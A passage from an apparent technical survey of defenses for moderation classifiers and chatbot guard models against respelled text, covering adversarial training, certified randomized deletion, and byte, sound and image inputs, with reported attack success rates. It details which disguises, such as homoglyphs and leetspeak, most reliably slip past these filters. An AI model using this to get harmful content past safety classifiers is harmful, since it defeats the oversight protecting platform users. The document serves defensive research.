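Training on altered text clearly helped with altered tweets, but much of the gain on altered Wikipedia comments may have come from flagging more comments of every kind. Precision on unaltered text fell in both collections, possibly because the program altered only words associated with toxicity, which made odd spelling itself a sign of toxicity in the training set.

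Kurita and colleagues point out that a defender would have to know which words people will alter, and that people can easily choose others. Their test didn't measure how much this matters, because they used the same list for the training and test alterations.

Le and colleagues kept their training and attack respellings further apart. They trained BERT on respellings from 34 million news comments, then attacked it with respellings gathered from other collections using Anthro. Averaged over three datasets, ordinary BERT missed 75% of the harmful texts it had caught before the attack. Three normalizers reduced that to 63%, and adversarial training to 35%. But the same search method produced both sets of respellings, so many spellings probably appeared in both.

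The benefit shrank when the attack could also use TextBugger's machine-made typos, which were not in the training set. Training then lowered the attack's success rate only from 82% to 72% on toxic comments and from 88% to 67% on cyberbullying. These figures cover only harmful texts, so they don't show whether training also increased false positives.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have the same problem. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained spam filters for text messages on some alterations and held others back for the test. When the held-back alterations resembled those in training, results on the two sets differed by at most 2.3 points. For homoglyphs, which look like ordinary letters but have different character codes, the gap was 19.8 points. A filter trained on dropped and swapped letters learns little about such characters. The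 gap matters in practice because homoglyphs arrived intact when the researchers sent test messages between real phones.

Salman and colleagues trained the filters on altered messages from the test set, which may have made the filters look better than they were. They also altered only spam, so odd spelling was again itself a sign of spam. They also recommend combining several models with different tokenizers and flagging a message if any model flags it. This catches more altered spam but also blocks more legitimate messages.

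*Antares-Smaug* (2026) controls for the amount of training. It compares versions of a classifier that assigns each text to one of several options, all fine-tuned on the same number of examples. In one version's training set, 761 examples were unaltered duplicates. In the others, those 761 examples contained various attacks. Training on character noise reduced the success rate of character noise by only 5.8 percentage points and that of Unicode alterations by 3.7. But training on one kind of inserted sentence stopped attacks that used other kinds almost as well as attacks that used the same kind. Inserted sentences share a form that a model can learn to ignore, while misspellings may have too little in common.

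Homoglyphs can be difficult to handle even for developers who know exactly what to expect. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a competition to detect AI-written text. Entrants had the code that generated the homoglyphs, yet the detection rate for text containing them was 49.2%, the lowest for any alteration. The two winning teams detected 97.7% of the AI-written texts across the whole test, so the low figure reflects what most entrants managed rather than a fixed limit. A lookup table could probably handle known homoglyphs with less effort than training.

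Guard models can also keep making mistakes on the kinds of alterations they were heavily trained on. Oblakov and colleagues trained a guard on more than 6,000 examples each of random capitals, inserted symbols and replaced symbols. It still missed 10% to 14% of harmful requests altered in these ways, compared with 4% of those in normal spelling, and it flagged 8% to 19% of harmless requests with the same alterations. It might have done much worse without this training, but these figures don't measure the difference.

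The Korean experiments by Lee and colleagues are more encouraging. Classifiers trained on both normal and altered sentences generally did better than those trained on either alone. Those trained only on altered sentences also worked well on normal ones. One classifier did better when trained on sentences with two alterations each than on sentences with more, even though the test included heavily altered text. The alterations in the lightly and heavily altered sentences came from the same set of rules, so this is evidence only that a model can cope with new combinations of familiar changes.

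A platform can retrain its classifier whenever a new trick appears, but the classifier may then get worse at detecting older ones. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, propose limiting this by keeping some examples of earlier alterations and training the updated detector to represent them as the old one did. A language model also generates possible meanings for each altered text, which the detector uses along with the text. This helps only after the platform has noticed the new trick and labeled examples of it.

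### One code for many spellings

Good results on tested spellings don't guarantee good results on untested ones. Jones and colleagues obtained a guarantee by converting many spellings to the same form before they reach the classifier. They took 100,000 common English words and grouped those that a single typo could confuse, counting only typos that leave the first and last letters in place. "Form" and "from" can share a group because swapping two letters turns one into the other. Every word in a group gets the same code, and a misspelling gets the code of the most common word it could have come from. "Mateial" and "matorial" can then both reach the classifier as "material".

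The drawback is that the classifier can't distinguish words within a group. In the simplest version, words that share a possible typo always go in the same group, which can link long chains of words. "Film" is one edit from "firm", "firm" from "form", and "form" from "forum", so all four get the same code. A finer version splits such groups when telling common words apart matters more than giving every possible typo of a word the same code.

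To check a sentence, the researchers list the codes that each word could turn into and run the classifier on every combination. With the finer groups, 66% of the sentences in a set of film reviews had only one possible combination. Having so few combinations makes it practical to calculate the exact accuracy against the worst allowed typos without searching for them.

With the finer groups, average accuracy was 76.1% on normal text and at least 71.3% with any typos the rules allowed. A system with a spelling corrector scored 78.2% on normal text but only 35.3% against a limited search for damaging typos, and a better search could have lowered that further. The system with the guarantee scored 10.1 points lower than ordinary BERT on normal text, which is a lot for a platform where most people spell normally.

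The method suits scrambled words particularly well. When Jones and colleagues allowed any order of the inner letters, the simpler groups guaranteed 81.4% accuracy, while ordinary BERT fell to 15.7% under an attack that searched for orders it would misclassify. Few English words differ only in the order of their inner letters, as Sperduti and Moreo found, so treating all the orders alike loses little information.

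The guarantee covers only the allowed typos. It excludes "m4terial" because it contains a digit, "mаterial" because it contains a Cyrillic "а", and "mateereal" because it is two edits away. The system assigns the same "unknown word" code to every string it can't match to a word, which could remove all the evidence the classifier needs.

### Deleting words at random

Randomized deletion gives a guarantee without grouping words. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, developed it for detecting malicious software, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, adapted it to text. It works in four steps:

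1. Make many copies of the text and delete each word from each copy with probability *p*, such as 0.9.
2. Classify every copy, using a model that has trained on such fragments.
3. Give the text the label that wins the most votes.
4. Calculate how many word edits the result is certain to withstand.

Suppose someone replaces *r* words. In a share *p*ʳ of the copies, all *r* replacements disappear, and what remains could equally have come from the original. The edits can therefore change the winner's share of the votes, μ, by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. The mathematics also covers inserted and deleted words. With two possible labels, the winner keeps its majority for any number of edits up to

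*r* = log(1.5 − μ) ÷ log *p*, rounded down

(With more labels, 1.5 − μ becomes (2 + the runner-up's share − μ) ÷ 2.)

If *p* is 0.9 and 95% of the copies are labeled spam, then *r* = log 0.55 ÷ log 0.9 = 5.67, which rounds down to 5, so no change to five or fewer words can alter the label. In practice, the system estimates μ from a sample and uses a cautious value, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. Huang and colleagues used 95% confidence. They classified 1,000 copies of each text to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate the certificate.

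These are the best settings for each of their datasets:

| Texts | Average length | Words deleted | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, with deletion | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News by topic | 38 words | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
| Film reviews | 231 words | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| Spam and normal email | 228 words | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 words | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
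| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 words | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

For email, half of the test messages had certificates covering at least six word edits, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Long emails evidently contain so many signs of spam that a tenth of the words is enough to identify it. Results were worse for film reviews, perhaps because a single word such as "not" can decide whether a review is positive.

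The defense also helped against changes the certificate didn't cover. When DeepWordBug searched for damaging character changes to the emails, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 80%, compared with 94% for the model with deletion. On film reviews, their accuracies were 30% and 50%, respectively.

### Why the certificates cover so little

The formula limits how many edits can be certified, because *p*ʳ has to be at least 0.5 even if every copy gets the same label. Deleting 90% of the words can certify at most six edits, and deleting less than half can't certify even one. Certifying more edits requires deleting more words, which leaves the classifier with smaller fragments. At 90% deletion, a ten-word comment is reduced to one word on average.

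The method could delete characters instead of words, but the remaining fragments would be hard to use. To certify eight character edits, enough to replace every letter of "material", the system would have to delete at least 91.7% of the characters, leaving about eight scattered letters from a 100-character comment.

The method covers far more edits in software because the files are so large. The malware detector in *RS-Del* was 96.5% accurate with 99.5% of the bytes deleted, compared with 98.9% without deletion, and half of the files had certificates covering at least 137 byte edits. However, 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file.

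Counting whole words suits respelling better in one respect, because "M4teri4l", "mateereal" and a version of "material" made entirely of homoglyphs each count as one edit, however many characters differ. But typing "material" with spaces between the letters makes it eight words and counts as eight edits, although people can still read it. A six-word certificate also doesn't cover an email with seven respelled words, which people could probably still understand.

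Edit distance also fits readability poorly in the other direction. "Naybor" is four character edits from "neighbor" but easy to understand when read aloud. "The course is now free" is only one edit from "The course is not free", which means the opposite. A classifier with a certificate of one character edit has to give both sentences the same label, even if the difference matters. The same applies to word edits, and *RS-Del* notes that a single substitution can turn "likes" into "loves" or "hates". A larger certificate is not always better, because it can force the classifier to ignore changes of meaning.

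A more useful guarantee would cover all the spellings that people read as the same word and exclude those they read as a different one. Jones and colleagues' groups are a step toward this, because developers can choose which spellings to group. But nobody has a complete list of readable spellings, and the reading experiments show that readability also depends on context and on how much of the surrounding text is altered.

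### Testing by someone who knows the defense

Without a guarantee, the only way to find out how well a defense works is to have people try to beat it. These testers need to know how the defense works, because real attackers will learn from their failed attempts. Machine learning has a long record of defenses that looked strong until they were tested this way. Huang and colleagues note in *RS-Del* that researchers defeated six of the nine defenses accepted at a major 2018 conference months before the conference took place, and defeated another thirteen defenses soon afterward.

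People testing a defense against respelling should know which alterations were in the training set, what the normalizer changes and how the system combines its scores. They should be free to choose alterations that the developers did not expect, while other people check that the altered text is still readable. The test should also include harmless respelled text, scored at the same threshold. Meta's trial of its normalizer with security specialists came close to this kind of test.

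The number of attempts also affects the score. In the *CERT-ED* experiments, Huang and colleagues gave each automated search ten minutes and counted any search that ran out of time as a failed attack. On the longest texts, one program ran out of time on every search, so the recorded accuracy under attack was 93.2%, the same as without an attack. This result reflects the time limit more than the strength of the defense. Such a score is only an upper limit on how well the classifier would do against someone with more time.

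## Trials of other inputs: bytes, sound and the look of the text

A third family of defenses changes the classifier's input. People understand "m4terial" because most of its letters are still there, "mateereal" because it sounds right, and "mаterial" with a Cyrillic "а" because it looks right. A tokenizer doesn't directly give the classifier any of this information. Researchers have tried giving classifiers the separate characters, the sound or the appearance of a text, hoping they will recognize respellings that developers haven't listed or trained them on.

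### Bytes

A byte-level model reads bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, rather than words from a vocabulary. A basic English character takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and most Chinese characters three.

| Spelling | Bytes |
|---|---|
| material | 109 97 116 101 114 105 97 108 |
| m4terial | 109 52 116 101 114 105 97 108 |
| mаterial (Cyrillic "а") | 109 208 176 116 101 114 105 97 108 |

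The toy tokenizer described earlier turned "m4terial" into four tokens, none of them the token for "material". When the word is read as bytes, replacing one letter leaves seven of the eight original bytes unchanged. But byte values don't reflect the shapes of letters, so nothing about 208 and 176 shows that the Cyrillic letter looks like the Latin one, whose byte is 97.

Single bytes carry little meaning, and they make the input long and therefore slow to process. Tay, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Charformer*, describe a model that learns how to group bytes as part of its training. In the version that Jigsaw used, the grouping works in five steps:

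1. Cut the text into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four, and average the bytes' embeddings within each block.
2. Give every block a score, using a formula learned in training.
3. At each position, convert the scores of the four blocks that cover it into weights that add up to 1.
4. Add the four blocks together, each multiplied by its weight.
5. Average neighboring positions, which halves the length of the input.

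These are the blocks that cover the letter "t", with invented scores:

| Block size | In "material" | In "m4terial" | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | t | 0 | 7% |
| 2 | te | te | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | mat | m4t | 2 | 53% |
| 4 | mate | m4te | 1 | 20% |

Each weight is *e* raised to the block's score, divided by the total for all four blocks. The digit changes two of the blocks and leaves the other two intact. A model that has learned to give "m4t" a low score will rely more on "t" and "te". None of the blocks covering the last four letters contains the digit at all. (The real model first mixes each byte with its neighbors, so the separation is less clean.)

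Lees and colleagues tested a byte-level classifier for Perspective in 2022. They altered English comments by giving each letter a chance, from 0 to 50%, of being replaced with a random choice from a handmade list of substitutes. Vowels could also turn into asterisks or disappear. They compared the byte-level model with the existing Perspective service and two token-based models, without training any of them on such text. All four did about equally well on normal spelling and got worse as the replacement rate rose, but the byte-level model did best at every rate above zero.

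Further training on comments altered at a 30% rate brought the byte-level model's AUC back to 0.860, its level on normal text. The token-based model mT5-small reached 0.845 after the same training, 0.021 below its score on normal text.

Lees and colleagues state that they did not intend their synthetic substitutions to be realistic. The training and test alterations came from the same list. At the highest rates, with half of the letters replaced and some vowels missing, many words may also have been unreadable. The models also differed in their training data, since the byte-level model had learned partly from billions of online comments and mT5 from web pages. This difference probably does not fully explain the byte-level model's lead, because the other token-based model had also learned from comments and still did worse on altered text.

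Perspective began using a larger byte-level model in December 2021, but only for ten newly added languages. It still used the older models for English comments at that point, so the English results do not describe what its users were getting.

More recent evidence comes from general-purpose models. *TokSuite* compares 14 models of about a billion parameters that differ only in their tokenizers, one of which simply splits text into bytes. The models answered easy multiple-choice questions in normal and altered text. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each lost:

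| Change to the text | Byte-level model | Average of all 14 | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English spelling and grammar errors | 4% | 11% | 4% (byte-level) |
| English typos, homoglyphs and spacing errors | 14% | 15% | 10% (TokenMonster) |
| The same kinds of noise in other languages | 18% | 21% | 18% (three models tied) |
| Decorative Unicode characters | 53% | 53% | 11% (XGLM) |
| All changes | 22% | 24% | 17% (TokenMonster) |

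Reading bytes helped with ordinary misspellings but hardly at all with English noise. TokenMonster did best overall, with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that it does well because it splits a given word the same way more consistently than other tokenizers do. XGLM did far better than the rest on decorative characters because it first applies NFKC normalization, a fixed rule that converts many of them to ordinary characters.

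The comparison put the byte-level model at some disadvantage because every model trained on the same number of tokens. That came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. *TokSuite* also left out newer byte-level models that learn how to group bytes, as Charformer does, because their architecture differs in other ways. There seem to be no published tests of those models as safety classifiers on respelled text.

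### Sound

The simplest way to represent sound is a phonetic code like the one in Anthro, which gives "material" and "mateereal" the same code, MA364. A classifier that received the code as well as the spelling could treat the two words alike. But "maturely" has that code too, and the code can't show that two words sound nearly the same. A pronunciation embedding, which is a list of numbers computed from a word's sounds, can show this because similar sounds can produce similar numbers.

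Much of this research is on Chinese, in which people often disguise a word by writing a different character with the same sound. Pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, makes the sound easy to look up. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ChineseBERT*, describe a version of BERT that builds three embeddings for every character:

- The character embedding identifies the character, as in an ordinary BERT.
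- The glyph embedding represents its shape. The system draws the character in three fonts, each as an image 24 pixels square, and a learned layer converts the pixels into numbers.
- The pinyin embedding represents its sound. A small network scans the pinyin letters and the tone two symbols at a time and keeps the strongest response to each pattern.

In the smaller version of the model, each embedding has 768 numbers. The system joins the character, pinyin and glyph embeddings into a list of 2,304 numbers, and another learned layer reduces it to 768 for the rest of the model. For example, 微 ("tiny") and 薇 (a plant name) are both pronounced "wei" and share most of their strokes. Their character embeddings can be unrelated, but their pinyin embeddings match and their glyph embeddings should be similar.

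Some characters have several pronunciations. For example, 乐 is "lè" when it means "happy" and "yuè" when it means "music". The software that supplies the pinyin chooses between them based on the surrounding text, so disguising the neighboring characters could also make it choose the wrong one.

Sun and colleagues wanted better language understanding in general, not protection against evasion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *RoChBert*, tested whether the extra inputs also made the model harder to fool. Their search program replaced up to a fifth of the characters in a text with others that looked or sounded similar, trying to change the model's decision. The table shows how often it succeeded:

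| Task | BERT | BERT with a spelling corrector | ChineseBERT | BERT with RoChBert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and hotel reviews | 69% | 71% | 43% | 35% |
| Film reviews | 60% | 63% | 59% | 29% |
| News by topic | 43% | 46% | 36% | 9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 36% | 36% | 35% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues call ChineseBERT's improvement "very limited". That is fair for film reviews and sentence pairs, but ChineseBERT lowered the attack success rate by 27 points on product and hotel reviews.

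RoChBert uses a network of 7,707 characters instead of using pictures or pinyin directly. The network has 109,706 links between characters that look or sound alike, and linked characters get similar embeddings. Developers add these embeddings when they fine-tune an existing model, and train it on altered text at the same time. Much of the benefit comes from this training. In the film review test, adding the character network alone lowered the attack success rate from 60% to 50%, training on altered text alone lowered it to 48%, and the complete system lowered it to 29%. Similarly, Eger and colleagues found that their visual defense against VIPER helped with part-of-speech labeling only when combined with adversarial training.

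The same search program produced both RoChBert's training examples and the test attacks. An attack with a different program had a success rate of 27% on film reviews, compared with 61% against ordinary BERT. The protection therefore did not depend on one search method, but both programs replaced characters with similar ones, and neither tried other disguises such as splitting characters into parts.

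Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *RoCBert*, moved the training on altered text to an earlier stage. During pretraining, their model saw each sentence together with an altered copy and learned to represent the two similarly. It also received sound and shape embeddings. The researchers then trained reduced versions with one part missing and tested them on news headlines, which a program had altered to cause mistakes:

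| Version | Accuracy, normal headlines | Accuracy, altered headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| Without sound | 54.7% | 42.1% |
| Without shape | 53.4% | 41.9% |
| Without pairing normal and altered sentences | 54.6% | 33.8% |

Dropping the paired sentences lowered accuracy on altered headlines about four times as much as dropping either sound or shape. The shape embeddings also needed their own pretraining. Without it, accuracy on altered headlines was 40.1%, lower than with no shape embeddings.

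Su and colleagues also ran a test much closer to real moderation. They labeled 50,000 messages from a popular chat platform and found about 2,000 toxic ones, 90% of which users had disguised. After training on part of this collection, the base version of RoCBert classified 87.1% of the test messages correctly, compared with 85.5% for ChineseBERT and 85.1% for ordinary BERT. The test set had only about 400 messages, so RoCBert got about six more right than ChineseBERT. The researchers point out that all the models had been trained on real disguises. A platform with thousands of labeled examples may therefore gain little from adding information about sound and shape.

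Representing text by its sound also removes distinctions that a classifier needs. Mandarin has about 400 syllables if tones are ignored, and RoCBert's vocabulary contains 14,642 Chinese characters, an average of about 37 per syllable. Many harmless phrases will therefore sound like a banned one. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) addresses this with a method that needs no training. A lookup finds every string that sounds like a word on a list of toxic terms, and a language model then uses the whole sentence to discard the harmless matches.

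A chat model's prompt can include the pinyin of the text. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) describes an early trial of this method, based on the idea that a sentence and its disguised version should have nearly the same pinyin. Guo and colleagues note that earlier studies judged the method ineffective, but it improved results in their own test of real posts.

### Appearance

To use the appearance of a text, a system first renders it as an image, as a screen would. Optical character recognition (OCR), which is used to read scanned documents, can then turn the image back into text for an existing classifier. OCR would probably read the Cyrillic "а" in "mаterial" as a Latin one, and a zero-width space doesn't show up in the image. OCR therefore has much the same effect as lookalike mapping but doesn't need a table. It doesn't help with "m4terial" or "mateereal", because an accurate reading reproduces the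 misspelling. It can also introduce errors, such as reading "rn" as "m".

The alternative is a model that works on the image itself. Wang and colleagues gave general-purpose models disguised Chinese posts both as text and as images. The table shows how many originally correct moderation decisions stayed correct:

| Disguise | Given as text (12 models) | Given as an image (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
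| Characters split into Chinese parts | 83.6% | 78.1% |
| Parts replaced with lookalikes from other scripts | 76.2% | 80.7% |

Images helped only with the lookalikes. Two of the models could not take images, so the columns are not exactly comparable.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to transcribe the text and reconstruct the original message before labelling it. The models first went wrong in reading the characters in 17% to 34% of cases and in recovering the message in 10% to 15%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. In another 27% to 39%, the models got both steps right but still gave the wrong label. Helping a model read the text better can't correct those last errors, many of which probably also occur with normal spelling.

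Pixel-based language models learn language from images of text from the start. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) introduced PIXEL, one such model. When PIXEL classified pairs of sentences by whether one contradicted the other, maps of the image areas behind its decisions were about as clear for altered text as for normal text. This suggests that PIXEL may cope with altered text, but the maps don't measure how often it made mistakes. PIXEL could also struggle with unfamiliar fonts without further training. A moderation system can avoid part of that problem by always rendering text in the same font, though decorative Unicode characters would still look unusual.

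A later model renders each word as a separate image of fixed size, so it can write text one token at a time. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) reports that the model withstands altered spelling better than earlier approaches. But the researchers assumed in their tests that an altered sentence would split into the same tokens as the original. It usually doesn't, so the results don't measure one of the main ways respelling does harm.

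The best-controlled comparison comes from speech search. In *PIXEL-KWS* (Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues, 2026), a user types a keyword and the system decides whether a recording contains it. The system draws each typed character as a 16-by-16-pixel image, which a small network converts into numbers. The researchers also built an otherwise identical version that looks up each character in a fixed list. They then replaced every letter for which they had a substitute, altering 67% of characters in the homoglyph test and 42% in the leetspeak test.

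The table gives equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal shares of keywords. Guessing would give a rate of 50%. In the hard test, the wrong keywords are easily confused with the right ones.

| Test | Input | Normal spelling | Homoglyphs | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Character list | 0.4% | 25.7% | 13.1% |
| Easy | Images | 0.4% | 2.7% | 9.3% |
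| Hard | Character list | 9.6% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Hard | Images | 9.6% | 20.8% | 31.7% |

Image input did not worsen performance on normal spelling and improved it greatly on homoglyphs. It helped much less with leetspeak, even though leetspeak altered fewer characters. A "4" looks little like most forms of "a". Kinoshita and colleagues argue that people can read leetspeak partly because a digit does not suggest a competing letter. A network that only compares shapes lacks that advantage.

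*Pixel-TTS* (2026) reports the same pattern in a system that reads text aloud. With the heaviest homoglyph substitution, that system's word error rate was 35%, compared with 120% for a text-based system (added words can push the rate above 100%). With leetspeak, the rates were 77% and 101%.

The finding most likely to carry over to safety classifiers is that a model can recognize a new homoglyph from its shape without having trained on it. The size of the benefit probably won't carry over, because the character-list system had never seen the substitute symbols, whereas a classifier trained on online comments has seen plenty of digits and some foreign letters. A safety classifier also has to judge what a whole message means, and matching a keyword to a recording does not test that. None of these experiments included a search for the most damaging substitutions. *When Vision Fails* (2023) found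 that visual changes too small to affect a human reader can make OCR and vision-based defenses fail, including in toxic content detection.

### Combining the views

ChineseBERT and RoCBert each combine several views of a text in one model. *MMBERT* (Xue, Dou and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach furthest, turning a Chinese post into synthetic speech and images of its words, then feeding both to a modified BERT along with the text. The model has separate components for text, speech and images, and a small router sets how much weight each one gets. The router gave more weight to speech when characters had been replaced with others that sound the same.

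Removing one view at a time shows what each contributed. ToxiCloakCN contains posts disguised with similar-sounding words or emoji, and ToxiCN contains ordinary posts.

| Model | Accuracy, disguised posts (ToxiCloakCN) | Accuracy, ordinary posts (ToxiCN) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.6% | 87.8% |
| ChineseBERT | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| MMBERT, text and images | 87.7% | 88.9% |
| MMBERT, text and speech | 91.2% | 90.1% |
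| MMBERT, all three | 94.3% | 93.3% |

Speech helped more than images, as expected, because the test set had many sound-based disguises and no lookalikes. Some of MMBERT's lead may come from its training, which taught it to match the speech and images of disguised posts to the undisguised text. The published figures also contain errors. BERT's F1 on the disguised posts is listed as 86.6, which is impossible because it is higher than both its precision and its detection rate. The accuracies may be sound, but another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

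Another option is to run a separate classifier for each view and act on the most suspicious score, so that a post is flagged if any one of them flags it. This raises detection and false alarms together. Suppose three classifiers each flag 1% of harmless posts and catch 60%, 50% and 40% of respelled harmful posts:

| System | Respelled harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 60% | 1% |
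| Any of the three, if their errors are independent | 88% | 3% |
| Any of the three, if their errors overlap completely | 60% | 1% |
| Any of the three, independent, with stricter thresholds | 73% | 1% |

If the three classifiers make independent errors and any one of them can flag a post, the combination misses 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% of harmful posts and correctly passes 0.99³ = 97% of harmless ones. On a site with 999,000 harmless posts and 1,000 respelled harmful ones, it would catch 280 more harmful posts than the best single classifier but wrongly flag about 19,700 more harmless ones, or about 70 for each extra catch.

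The last row shows a fairer comparison. To keep the total share of harmless posts flagged at 1%, each classifier can flag only about 0.33% of them. If the stricter thresholds lower the classifiers' detection rates to 45%, 35% and 25%, the combination catches 73%, and its gain over the best single classifier shrinks from 28 points to 13. All these rates are invented, and real classifiers would make some of the same errors. For example, a new code word could get past all three.

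A joined model can weigh one input against another. It could learn that "materiel" is a real word even though it sounds like "material", whereas a separate sound classifier might flag it every time. But it learns this only from suitable examples, and if all its training text is spelled normally, it will probably rely on the spelling alone. Separate classifiers are easier to replace one at a time, and moderators can see which one flagged a text.

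Extra views of the text also take extra computing. MMBERT needed 6.3 milliseconds per text on an Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 3.5 for BERT. At Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day, the additional 2.8 milliseconds would occupy about 16 such processors around the clock if each handled one text at a time. The itemized count of MMBERT's computation leaves out the speech synthesizer, and the 6.3 milliseconds probably does too, so the full amounts would be higher. Images can take less computing if a system draws each character once and stores the result, as PIXEL-KWS does. Perspective's large byte-level model took about 200 milliseconds per request, although a smaller version took 45 in a load test. Such delays matter less when the classifier screens text for a chatbot that takes seconds to answer.

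Perspective is the only deployed moderation service in any of these trials, and it added bytes but not sound or images. Nobody seems to have published a trial of sound or image inputs on a guard model for a chatbot. One obstacle is that a guard built from an existing language model inherits that model's tokenizer. Sun and colleagues had to train ChineseBERT from scratch because its inputs did not fit the original BERT. RoChBert avoids this by adding sound and shape during fine-tuning, so its method would be easier to try on a guard.
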